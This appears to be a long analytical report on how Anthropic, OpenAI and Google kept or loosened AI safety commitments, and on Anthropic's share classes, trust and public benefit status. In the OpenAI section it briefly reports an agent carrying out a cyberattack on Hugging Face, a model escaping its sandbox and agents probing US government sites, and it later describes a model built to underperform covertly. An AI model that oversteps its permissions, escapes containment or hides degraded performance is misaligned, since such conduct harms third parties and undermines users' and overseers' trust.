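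## Which commitments were kept and which were loosened

Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind lasted 29 months, and Google's promise not to build AI for weapons lasted almost seven years. Both companies cited competition when they dropped these promises, and neither was under government sanctions at the time. But Anthropic has kept the two military restrictions the government punished it for.

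### Anthropic's framework from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, such as the ASL-3 standard against chemical and biological misuse. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models improve faster than the company can add safeguards.

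Anthropic never promised the pause more directly than that, and it reserved the right to revise its commitments if rivals did not match them. Its staff apparently took the promise more seriously. The essay cites a longtime critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Traders on a prediction market first put the chance that Anthropic would ever pause at about a third, and by June 2026 at about 2 percent. They may not have expected a broken promise, since Anthropic would not have needed to pause if its safeguards were always ready in time.

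The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, kept the central promise "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" but loosened many of the details. Anthropic published a list of requirements it had not fully met in the policy's first year, and the new version relaxed several of them.

| Requirement in 2023 | What happened | Version of October 2024 |
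|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Anthropic finished its latest tests three days late | Test every six months, or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power |
| Design tests to give warning while a danger is still a sixfold scale-up away | Tests in one area were not designed to do this | Give informal estimates instead |
| Test autonomy with specified tasks | Anthropic used different tasks without updating the policy | No fixed tests, but Anthropic must argue that a model is far from the threshold |

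Anthropic said the three-month schedule had made its teams rush, and that nobody could yet calculate a precise safety margin. Those reasons are sensible, and a three-day delay probably harmed nobody, but outsiders lost the numbers they could have used to judge the company.

SaferAI made the first of its two cuts to Anthropic's score within a week, lowering the company from "moderate" to "weak". According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI objected to exactly this loss of verifiable measures. The second cut, in October 2025, is harder to interpret. Anthropic had issued only two small updates in the meantime, so SaferAI may have been reacting to those, to something else the company did, or to a change in how it grades. The grades also measure how well a company plans to manage risk, not whether it keeps its commitments.

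The two small updates did matter. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below, saying that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and later that month it put ASL-3 into effect for the first time. Anthropic argued that a biological attack would more likely come from users who tricked a model into helping them than from an employee who stole the model. That may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard shortly before having to meet it, which invites suspicion.

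### The rewrite of February 2026

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the second group. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic blamed the collective action problem and the difficulty of meeting the highest safety levels alone. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and danger thresholds that had proved ambiguous. For example, it had supported a long laboratory trial on biological weapons to find out how much its models helped people. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

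Anthropic's public statements emphasized competition. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Yet competition had not forced a choice between pausing and falling behind. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise because it expected to be unable to keep it. In its defence, it could have kept the promise on paper by defining the next safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It said it had considered this but decided that doing so would undermine the spirit of the policy.

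Many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund were more sympathetic. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, they argued that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and that an honest account of its limits was better than a promise nobody would keep. They also warned that companies that had copied Anthropic's framework might now loosen their own commitments too.

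### The current text and its first test

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, and the version of 8 July was still current on 2 December. That version commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

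Anthropic's commitment to pause does not cover the most likely situation, in which a rival is close behind and cannot show that its models are safe. Anthropic may still pause then, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so whenever that would make its own models safer.

A model counts as highly capable if it passes a threshold for automated AI research, and one way to pass is for AI to double the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

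*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

Earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic to put adequate safeguards in place before going further, or stop. The current version requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals are demonstrably safe, and neither seems likely with several companies close together. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the old rule would have stopped it, because that rule defined its threshold differently and Anthropic might have had the safeguards ready.

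The November announcement also counts in Anthropic's favour. In July, the company had narrowed the threshold to exclude cases in which AI speeds up research but overall progress stays constant. Four months later, just before selling shares to the public, it announced that it had crossed the threshold anyway. A company that had revised its policy only to avoid trouble would probably not have made that announcement.

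### OpenAI's exception and its pauses

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revision added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

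Anthropic had put a similar exception in its own policy six months earlier. Google DeepMind likewise said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. All three companies had made their promises partly conditional on what their rivals did before Anthropic dropped the pause.

OpenAI then stopped alone twice, though these exceptions suggest that no leading company would. It first halted development in July 2026, after the disclosure that one of its agents had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test it.

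In early September, Altman talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Two weeks later, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models without waiting for its rivals. It had just disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites, and it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On 28 September it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

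OpenAI says the September pause hurt it competitively, but how much is unclear. The company was so short of computing power that month that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and pausing training may have freed some capacity for paying customers. It was also under pressure from lawmakers and its own staff after several embarrassing incidents. Karnofsky had worried about a company pausing because of a danger it could not demonstrate. OpenAI paused under better conditions, and it could point to things its agents had already done.

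### Google's weapons pledge

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after its employees revolted over Project Maven. It pledged not to pursue certain applications, including weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

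On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list and promised instead to use appropriate human oversight and respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead in AI. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security.

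This was partly an argument about the public good, since someone who believes that a hostile state will otherwise have the best military AI can think it wrong for Google to refuse military work. But military contracts were also becoming more valuable, and the employees who had forced the pledge had lost much of their influence. Fourteen months after removing the list, Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon.

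The company has still turned down some military work. For example, it left the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review. But it gave up a public statement that employees could quote when they objected to a project.

### Do narrow promises last longer?

The record is mixed on whether narrow, public promises that are easy to check outlast broad ones that bind a single company. One might expect them to, because their meaning is clear and breaking them is embarrassing.

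| Promise | Scope | Who could check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Broad | Mostly insiders | Dropped after 29 months |
| Anthropic: test models every three months | Narrow | Mostly insiders | Loosened after 13 months |
| Anthropic: two military restrictions | Narrow | The customer | Kept despite sanctions |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Fairly narrow | Employees and, for public contracts, outsiders | Dropped after 80 months |
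| OpenAI: no military use | Narrow | Employees and, for public contracts, outsiders | Removed in January 2024 |
| OpenAI: adequate safeguards before release | Broad | Mostly insiders | Exception added after 16 months |

Google's pledge lasted much longer than Anthropic's pause, as the hypothesis predicts. But OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" uses was at least as narrow as Google's pledge, and OpenAI deleted it from its usage policy without drawing attention to the change. The Intercept then reported the deletion. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission. A company can still withdraw a promise even when outsiders can easily check whether it is being kept, though it would struggle to break that promise in secret.

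Anthropic's two restrictions are also a biased example. It gave up most of its other limits on military use during negotiations with the Pentagon. These two were presumably the ones it cared about most, so their survival may show little about narrow promises in general.

Cost may matter more than scope. Keeping the two restrictions put the Pentagon agreement, worth about $100 million a year, at risk. A pause in training could cost more, even without government involvement. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $33 billion between February and May 2026. If a three-month pause had delayed a tenth of that growth by three months, Anthropic would have lost about $0.8 billion in sales ($3.3 billion × 0.25), or eight times the yearly value of the agreement. The sanctions put far larger sums at risk, but Anthropic made its promise about weapons and surveillance before anyone had threatened it with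 sanctions.

Companies seem to keep safety commitments that require little sacrifice. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding more ways around its biological weapons filters than the outside researchers it pays to look for them. It described the goal as nonbinding and had only "moderate confidence" of reaching it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own assessment, it succeeded in October 2026, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. The work made Anthropic's products safer without delaying any of them.

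Companies can keep broad promises too. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as its policy required, though it was not certain its model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra fits its general promise to release models only with adequate safeguards.

Disclosure can help even when a company has promised nothing. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that made the model perform worse when someone appeared to be using it to develop a rival's advanced AI. Anthropic had mentioned the safeguard in a 319-page document, and customers might never have known about it otherwise. Researchers found the passage within hours. About a day later the company apologised and began telling users when the safeguard was active, though it kept the restriction.

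All six promises in the table bound only the company that made them, so they cannot show whether shared promises last longer. Encouragingly, California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish safety frameworks, a practice that began voluntarily, though a company can still weaken its framework.

### Learning or convenience

Companies reply that a policy on such a new technology has to change as they learn more. Anthropic has called its framework a "living document", and some of its revisions are easy to defend this way. It learned that its tests were worse when it ran them frequently. It also added requirements, including regular reports on the risks of its models and, in some cases, outside review of those reports.

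Revisions are more likely to reflect learning, rather than convenience, if they tighten some commitments as well as loosening others. Anthropic's do both, although the new requirements mostly oblige it to explain its decisions, while the ones it removed could have stopped it from building a model. A revision is more suspicious if it comes shortly before the old rule would have become burdensome, as with the insider exclusion of May 2025.

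Learning is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic ended its commitment to pause. Anthropic did learn that its thresholds were ambiguous, but it could have responded by promising to pause whenever it was in doubt. It chose not to because of what it expected its rivals to do.

### Competition and political punishment

On this record, companies have loosened more commitments because of competition than because of political punishment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all mentioned rivals, or a race between countries, when they weakened a promise or added an exception. Only Anthropic has faced formal sanctions over a usage restriction, and it kept the restriction.

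Hegseth's ultimatum probably did not prompt Anthropic to drop the pause, although Anthropic published the new policy on the day he delivered it. The goal about biological weapons filters, which belongs to the same overhaul, is dated 19 February, five days earlier, and a rewrite of that length must have taken much longer than a day. The wider quarrel with the Pentagon was already under way and could have influenced the decision, though dropping the pause did nothing to meet the Pentagon's demands.

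A government that declines to bind every company also leaves each one under competitive pressure to loosen its commitments. Anthropic gave the lack of regulation as a reason for its retreat. When OpenAI stopped training in September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He did not punish OpenAI for its pause, but he did not offer to help get other companies to join it.

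One case is too few to show that punishment seldom works. It may mainly influence companies that were never punished. A company that saw what happened to Anthropic could decide not to ask for the same restrictions, which would leave no broken promise to record. Google removed its pledge two weeks after Trump took office, long before the dispute with Anthropic, but it may already have expected the government to reward military cooperation.

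### Proposals for shared limits

If competition is the main problem, companies need limits that also bind their rivals. Anthropic took this position in its prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow its research only if the whole industry does. He also reports that Anthropic told investors it could lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI, which is the process it would have to slow down.

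In November, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure on 22 November, and Altman and Brockman, its president, set out the principles eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI would sooner give up on superintelligence altogether than let people lose control of their future, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

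Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI measures it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, those are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

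Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at one may mean something different at another. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good answers. Kaplan noted that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A limit on perplexity alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous.

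The objection is strong, though it also suits Anthropic, which would otherwise have to accept a limit designed by its main rival. It applies only to the measure, and Anthropic supports the idea of a shared limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and limit how fast companies may use AI to improve AI. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

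Amodei also wants every leading developer to give evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for its rivals, and has since begun. These evaluators could give every company's models the same secret test, which would make the scores comparable. They would still need a measure that captures reinforcement learning, and a law or agreement requiring every company to let them in.

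## How Anthropic's trust, founder share and public benefit status work

AI companies have not yet agreed on shared limits, so Anthropic's commitments still depend on the people who control Anthropic. Seven co-founders control the vote for three of the seven board seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, fills the other four. Outside investors own most of the company, but they can't elect a director unless the founders agree with them or are deadlocked. This structure protects Anthropic well against shareholders who want higher profits, but much less well against a hostile government or a rival that pulls ahead. It also gives the founders more power than they had when the dispute with the Pentagon began.

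### Five classes of shares

Anthropic describes five classes of shares in its prospectus. Two carry a claim on the company's profits, and the other three carry only voting rights.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
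| F | The founders, through a company they own jointly | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together carry 49.9 percent of the general vote no matter how many Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

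Anthropic's largest business partners hold Class N shares, which exclude them from the general vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, so the two own more than a quarter of the company but cannot vote for its directors. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public one. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share if its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

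These partners have other ways to apply pressure. Several of them supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts set when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to influence Anthropic.

### The founders' share

The single Class F share belongs to a company called the Founder LLC. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists its members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not among them, although Anthropic told Dina it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

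The members cast all the Class F votes together. If no majority of them agrees, the Class F votes split the same way as the Class A votes. A deadlock among the founders would therefore leave the decision to the public shareholders they normally outvote.

According to Lichtenberg, each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Together the seven own about a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and a founder can keep a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98 percent.

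The Class F share lapses only after the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. If three remained, any two of them could direct 50.1 percent of the general vote. If those two had given away 98 percent of their shares, they would own less than 0.1 percent of the company.

Anthropic justifies this by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported a more specific motive, which was to insulate the company's leaders from outside shareholders. Those leaders had never had extra votes before. The Class F share did not exist until the company went public in November, so it does not explain Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026.

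Outside shareholders will gain some power if the Class F share lapses, but slowly, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board. KSL reports that the board will then split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only part of it in any one year.

### The trust

The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. The trust's influence over the board has grown since 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a plan for trustees to choose one of five directors, then two and eventually three. According to Zinner, the trustees have had the right to elect four of seven since February 2026.

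The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who joined in October. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit.

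Trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee, so she can object to an appointment in advance but can't veto it. Nasdaq normally requires nominating committees to be independent of management, but she can serve because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" exempt from the rule.

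The trust can check Anthropic only through the directors it chooses. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it said the trust provided "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", and stressed that trustees hold no equity and take no share of profits. But Popular AI reports that Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and replace directors who ignore their advice.

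Even the trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks. Zinner notes that one of its four seats requires additional approval, so the trustees can fill only three on their own. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter then in force, found that one of the four seats was empty in early October. Jay Kreps had resigned from it in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so for over four months he could have decided a vote that split along those lines.

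### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues, as quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, called this "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders. Critics feared this power could make the trust useless, since investors might abolish it as soon as it interfered with their profits.

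The charter was more protective than feared. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version of the charter, concluded that the Class T share would last until the trust agreed to convert it into ordinary stock, and that Anthropic could not take away the holder's powers before then. The charter did define a large shareholder majority. In the wording the analysis quotes, one way to reach that majority was to win 85 percent of the general vote, excluding the trust's share. Another was to win set proportions of several classes, including 75 percent of most of the voting preferred stock, the kind that private investors held.

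That analysis suggested that the power to act without the trustees might be in the trust agreement, a separate contract. loops reached the same conclusion in October 2026. The trust agreement was still private then, so outsiders spent three years arguing about the safeguard without seeing the document that might override it. A voting agreement that could conceivably limit which directors the trust may choose was also private.

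The public offering changed who could threaten the trust. Because the founders now hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, investors can't form a majority without them. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That makes the Class E shares important, because employees could decide whether the founders prevail. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the structure as very hard to change because several groups must agree. This makes a sudden takeover unlikely, but founders and employees work together every day and could find it easier to agree than thousands of scattered investors would.

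Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone who does not support its mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Delaware law determines how much that requirement would achieve.

### What Delaware law requires

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can spend freely on good causes if they can connect the spending to shareholders' long-term interests. They risk losing in court if they admit to putting something else first. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a measure that the founders of craigslist, the classified advertising site, had adopted against eBay, a shareholder. The judge would not accept a policy that openly aimed at something other than the company's economic value.

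A public benefit corporation avoids this problem because its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets, so in the model used earlier in this report, directors could give the public's gain a weight (w) of 0.1 or 0.9 and plausibly claim to have struck a balance.

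The law also protects directors who make such a choice. They meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and avoid a decision so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Owning the company's shares does not normally count as a conflict. These rules protect a board equally whether it gives up a billion dollars to keep a safety commitment or drops the commitment to save the money.

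Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need a minimum stake. In an unlisted company, the minimum is 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, it is 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May, an investor would have needed about $19 billion of stock. Since the listing, about 24,000 shares at the offer price would be enough. Several shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold.

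In principle, people who care about AI safety could now pool $2 million of shares and sue Anthropic for neglecting its purpose. Investors who wanted more profit could do the same. Winning would be much harder than bringing a case, because both groups would face the same standard, which is lenient toward directors. The trust itself does not appear to qualify to sue, because its single share has no market value, but it can replace directors.

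People outside the company can't enforce its purpose. By law, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Without this rule, almost anyone could sue Anthropic, since its stated purpose is to benefit humanity. But the rule also means that if the government watched someone with Claude's help, that person could not sue the directors for failing to balance their interests. Hart and Zingales doubt benefit corporations because courts would struggle to enforce a broad mission, but people who own no shares face a greater obstacle, since they can't bring a case to enforce it.

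Delaware requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public purpose. The state also lets a company give up its public benefit status by amending its charter, which takes a majority of the vote unless the charter sets a higher threshold. The founders could supply that majority, but the board must first propose the amendment, so directors chosen by the trust could block it.

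Directors might not use such freedom to help anyone but shareholders. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, discussed what would make safety commitments last when they conflict with profit. Tallarita's earlier research gives some reason for pessimism. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms under state laws that let directors consider employees, customers and communities. The directors obtained gains for shareholders, and often for executives, but almost nothing for the other groups. Anthropic's directors have a duty, not just permission, to consider other people, and most of them answer to trustees with no financial stake in the company. Those differences may matter, but no comparable sale or dispute has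 tested them.

### When shareholders want to drop a restriction

Suppose Anthropic turns down another government contract, its shares fall, and a group of investors proposes dropping the usage restriction that led to the refusal. If the founders vote against the proposal, it fails even if every other shareholder supports it. If the founders are deadlocked and 60 percent of Class A votes favour the proposal, the Class F votes split the same way and it passes with 60 percent.

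The restriction could still survive. Under Delaware law, directors run the company, so a shareholder resolution about contract terms would normally be only advisory. The investors could not replace a majority of the board, because the trust chooses four of the directors. They could sue, but directors who had considered the cost and written down their reasons would probably win.

Unhappy investors can always sell. A 10 percent fall from the offer price would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper, or about $400 million for a founder who had already given away 80 percent of their shares. It would also reduce the value of employees' shares and raise the cost of the next share sale. Shareholders can make a commitment more expensive to keep, but management and the board still decide whether to keep it. Anthropic's structure is better prepared for this situation than for the other two considered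 here.

### When founders and trustees disagree about a release

If the founders want to release a powerful model that the trustees think is too dangerous, the trustees can't forbid it, since they have no authority over management. They may also hear about it late. The charter that loops examined required Anthropic to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares, but the examples loops gives don't include an ordinary release to customers.

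The trustees' best option would be to act through the board. The four directors they elect could outvote the other three, order Dario Amodei to hold the model back and dismiss him if he refused. Two of them, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, so they should know about the danger. But directors must use their own judgement rather than just follow the trustees' instructions. If they sided with the founders, the trustees would have to remove them and find replacements, by which time the model might already be in use.

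It is also unclear whether the decision would reach the board. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic left such decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who had to share them with the board and the trust before going ahead. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any "explicit mandate" in the prospectus to defer to the board. OpenAI's rules are clearer, since they give a committee of its controlling nonprofit written authority to halt a release.

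If the board stopped the release, the founders might ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Employees would have a financial reason to agree, because a successful new model would probably raise the value of their shares. But many of them joined Anthropic because they worry about dangerous AI, so the founders could lose the vote and some of their best researchers. The formal rules favour the trustees if directors who agree with them hold all four of their seats. The founders have a practical advantage because they run the company every day and know its models better than any trustee does.

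### When the government threatens a ban

In the third situation, a government tells Anthropic to drop a usage restriction or lose access to federal customers and their contractors. Management decides how to respond under the board's supervision, without a vote by any class of shareholders, as Amodei did in February when he negotiated with Hegseth and then refused. The trustees could press directors to refuse or comply, but they can't sign or reject a contract.

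Public benefit status would protect the directors whether they refused or agreed. They could justify refusing, even at a loss as large as the $3 billion assumed earlier for Anthropic's worst case, by citing the people whom mass surveillance would harm. They could justify agreeing by citing employees who might lose their jobs or soldiers who might need the software. A court would be unlikely to find either choice outside the range of ordinary judgement.

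Anthropic's structure blocks one way a president can put pressure on a company, which is through its shareholders. When Trump demanded in August 2025 that Intel's chief executive resign, shareholders who feared for their money had a reason to want the same thing. Anthropic's shareholders could not remove Amodei even if they wanted to. A president would have to persuade the board, most of whose members answer to trustees who own no shares in the company.

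But a government can hurt Anthropic without going through its shareholders, as the June export controls showed. In the earlier model's terms, the structure can put people with a high w in charge, but it does not reduce the loss, L, that the government can impose. If that loss threatened the company's survival, even directors who cared only about the public might give in, because a bankrupt Anthropic could not keep any commitments. If Congress required AI companies to provide a service, directors could not use their duty of balance to justify breaking the law.

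Control by a small group may make Anthropic easier to pressure in some ways. A government that wanted to change the company's policy would have to win over four trustees or a majority of the seven founders, and could offer them appointments or threaten them with investigations. There is no evidence that any official has tried this. Fontaine's and Liddell's experience in Washington could help the company resist such pressure or negotiate a compromise.

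### How much depends on the founders and trustees

Frazier called Anthropic's structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees have since chosen their own successors. Frazier thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Both could be true, since a trustee who shares the founders' beliefs will defend those beliefs against investors but may be slow to question the founders.

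Mowshowitz is more critical. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over only after most of them have left. He also calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees made their name in AI safety, which supports that description. To judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, they would have to rely heavily on experts, many of whom work for Anthropic.

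The company answers the charge that trustees are inexperienced in AI by saying that such expertise is only part of the job. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the aim was to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit against the public benefit when decisions have consequences far beyond the company. On this view, a trustee needs sound judgement about the public interest and the independence to act on it, and can get technical advice from others. That is a reasonable answer, but it does not explain how trustees would know when to distrust the company's advice.

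The structure offers even less protection if the founders come to believe the two military restrictions are a mistake. Public shareholders can't stop them from dropping the restrictions, and may not want to. Customers and citizens have no right to sue over Anthropic's purpose. Only the directors chosen by the trust could insist on keeping the restrictions, and founders and employees together might then overrule the trust. The restrictions survived in February because the founders believed in them, and the Class F share now makes the company depend more on what the founders believe.

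The trust can also do little about a rival's lead. It already existed when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The trustees may have accepted the company's argument that stopping alone could make the world less safe, so the decision does not prove they were powerless. The argument would be just as strong if Anthropic had no investors, so people with no financial interest can find it persuasive.

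### What the stock market listing changes

As a listed company, Anthropic must publish audited accounts and describe its main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. This can indirectly help to enforce a safety commitment. If Anthropic told investors that it followed a safeguard and secretly dropped it, shareholders who lost money could claim that it had deceived them, but not that it had to keep the safeguard. The listing has already led to one important safety disclosure, Anthropic's statement in November that it had passed its threshold for automated AI research.

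Daily trading also lets more people connected with the company see what a commitment costs them. An employee of a private company may hold shares that are hard to value or sell. Once those shares trade every day, the employee can check how much each decision has changed their value. Even someone who wanted to give away as much money as possible would have a reason to oppose a costly restriction, because Anthropic's charitable plans depend on the share price too. Lichtenberg reports that the company put 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund, and at the offer price those were worth about $70 billion.

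The greatest new pressure on Anthropic may come from its suppliers. Zinner puts the company's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, which would not quite cover the payments due in those 12 months. If a government order cut revenue by a fifth, Anthropic would lose about $13 billion a year, while its payments to suppliers would stay the same.

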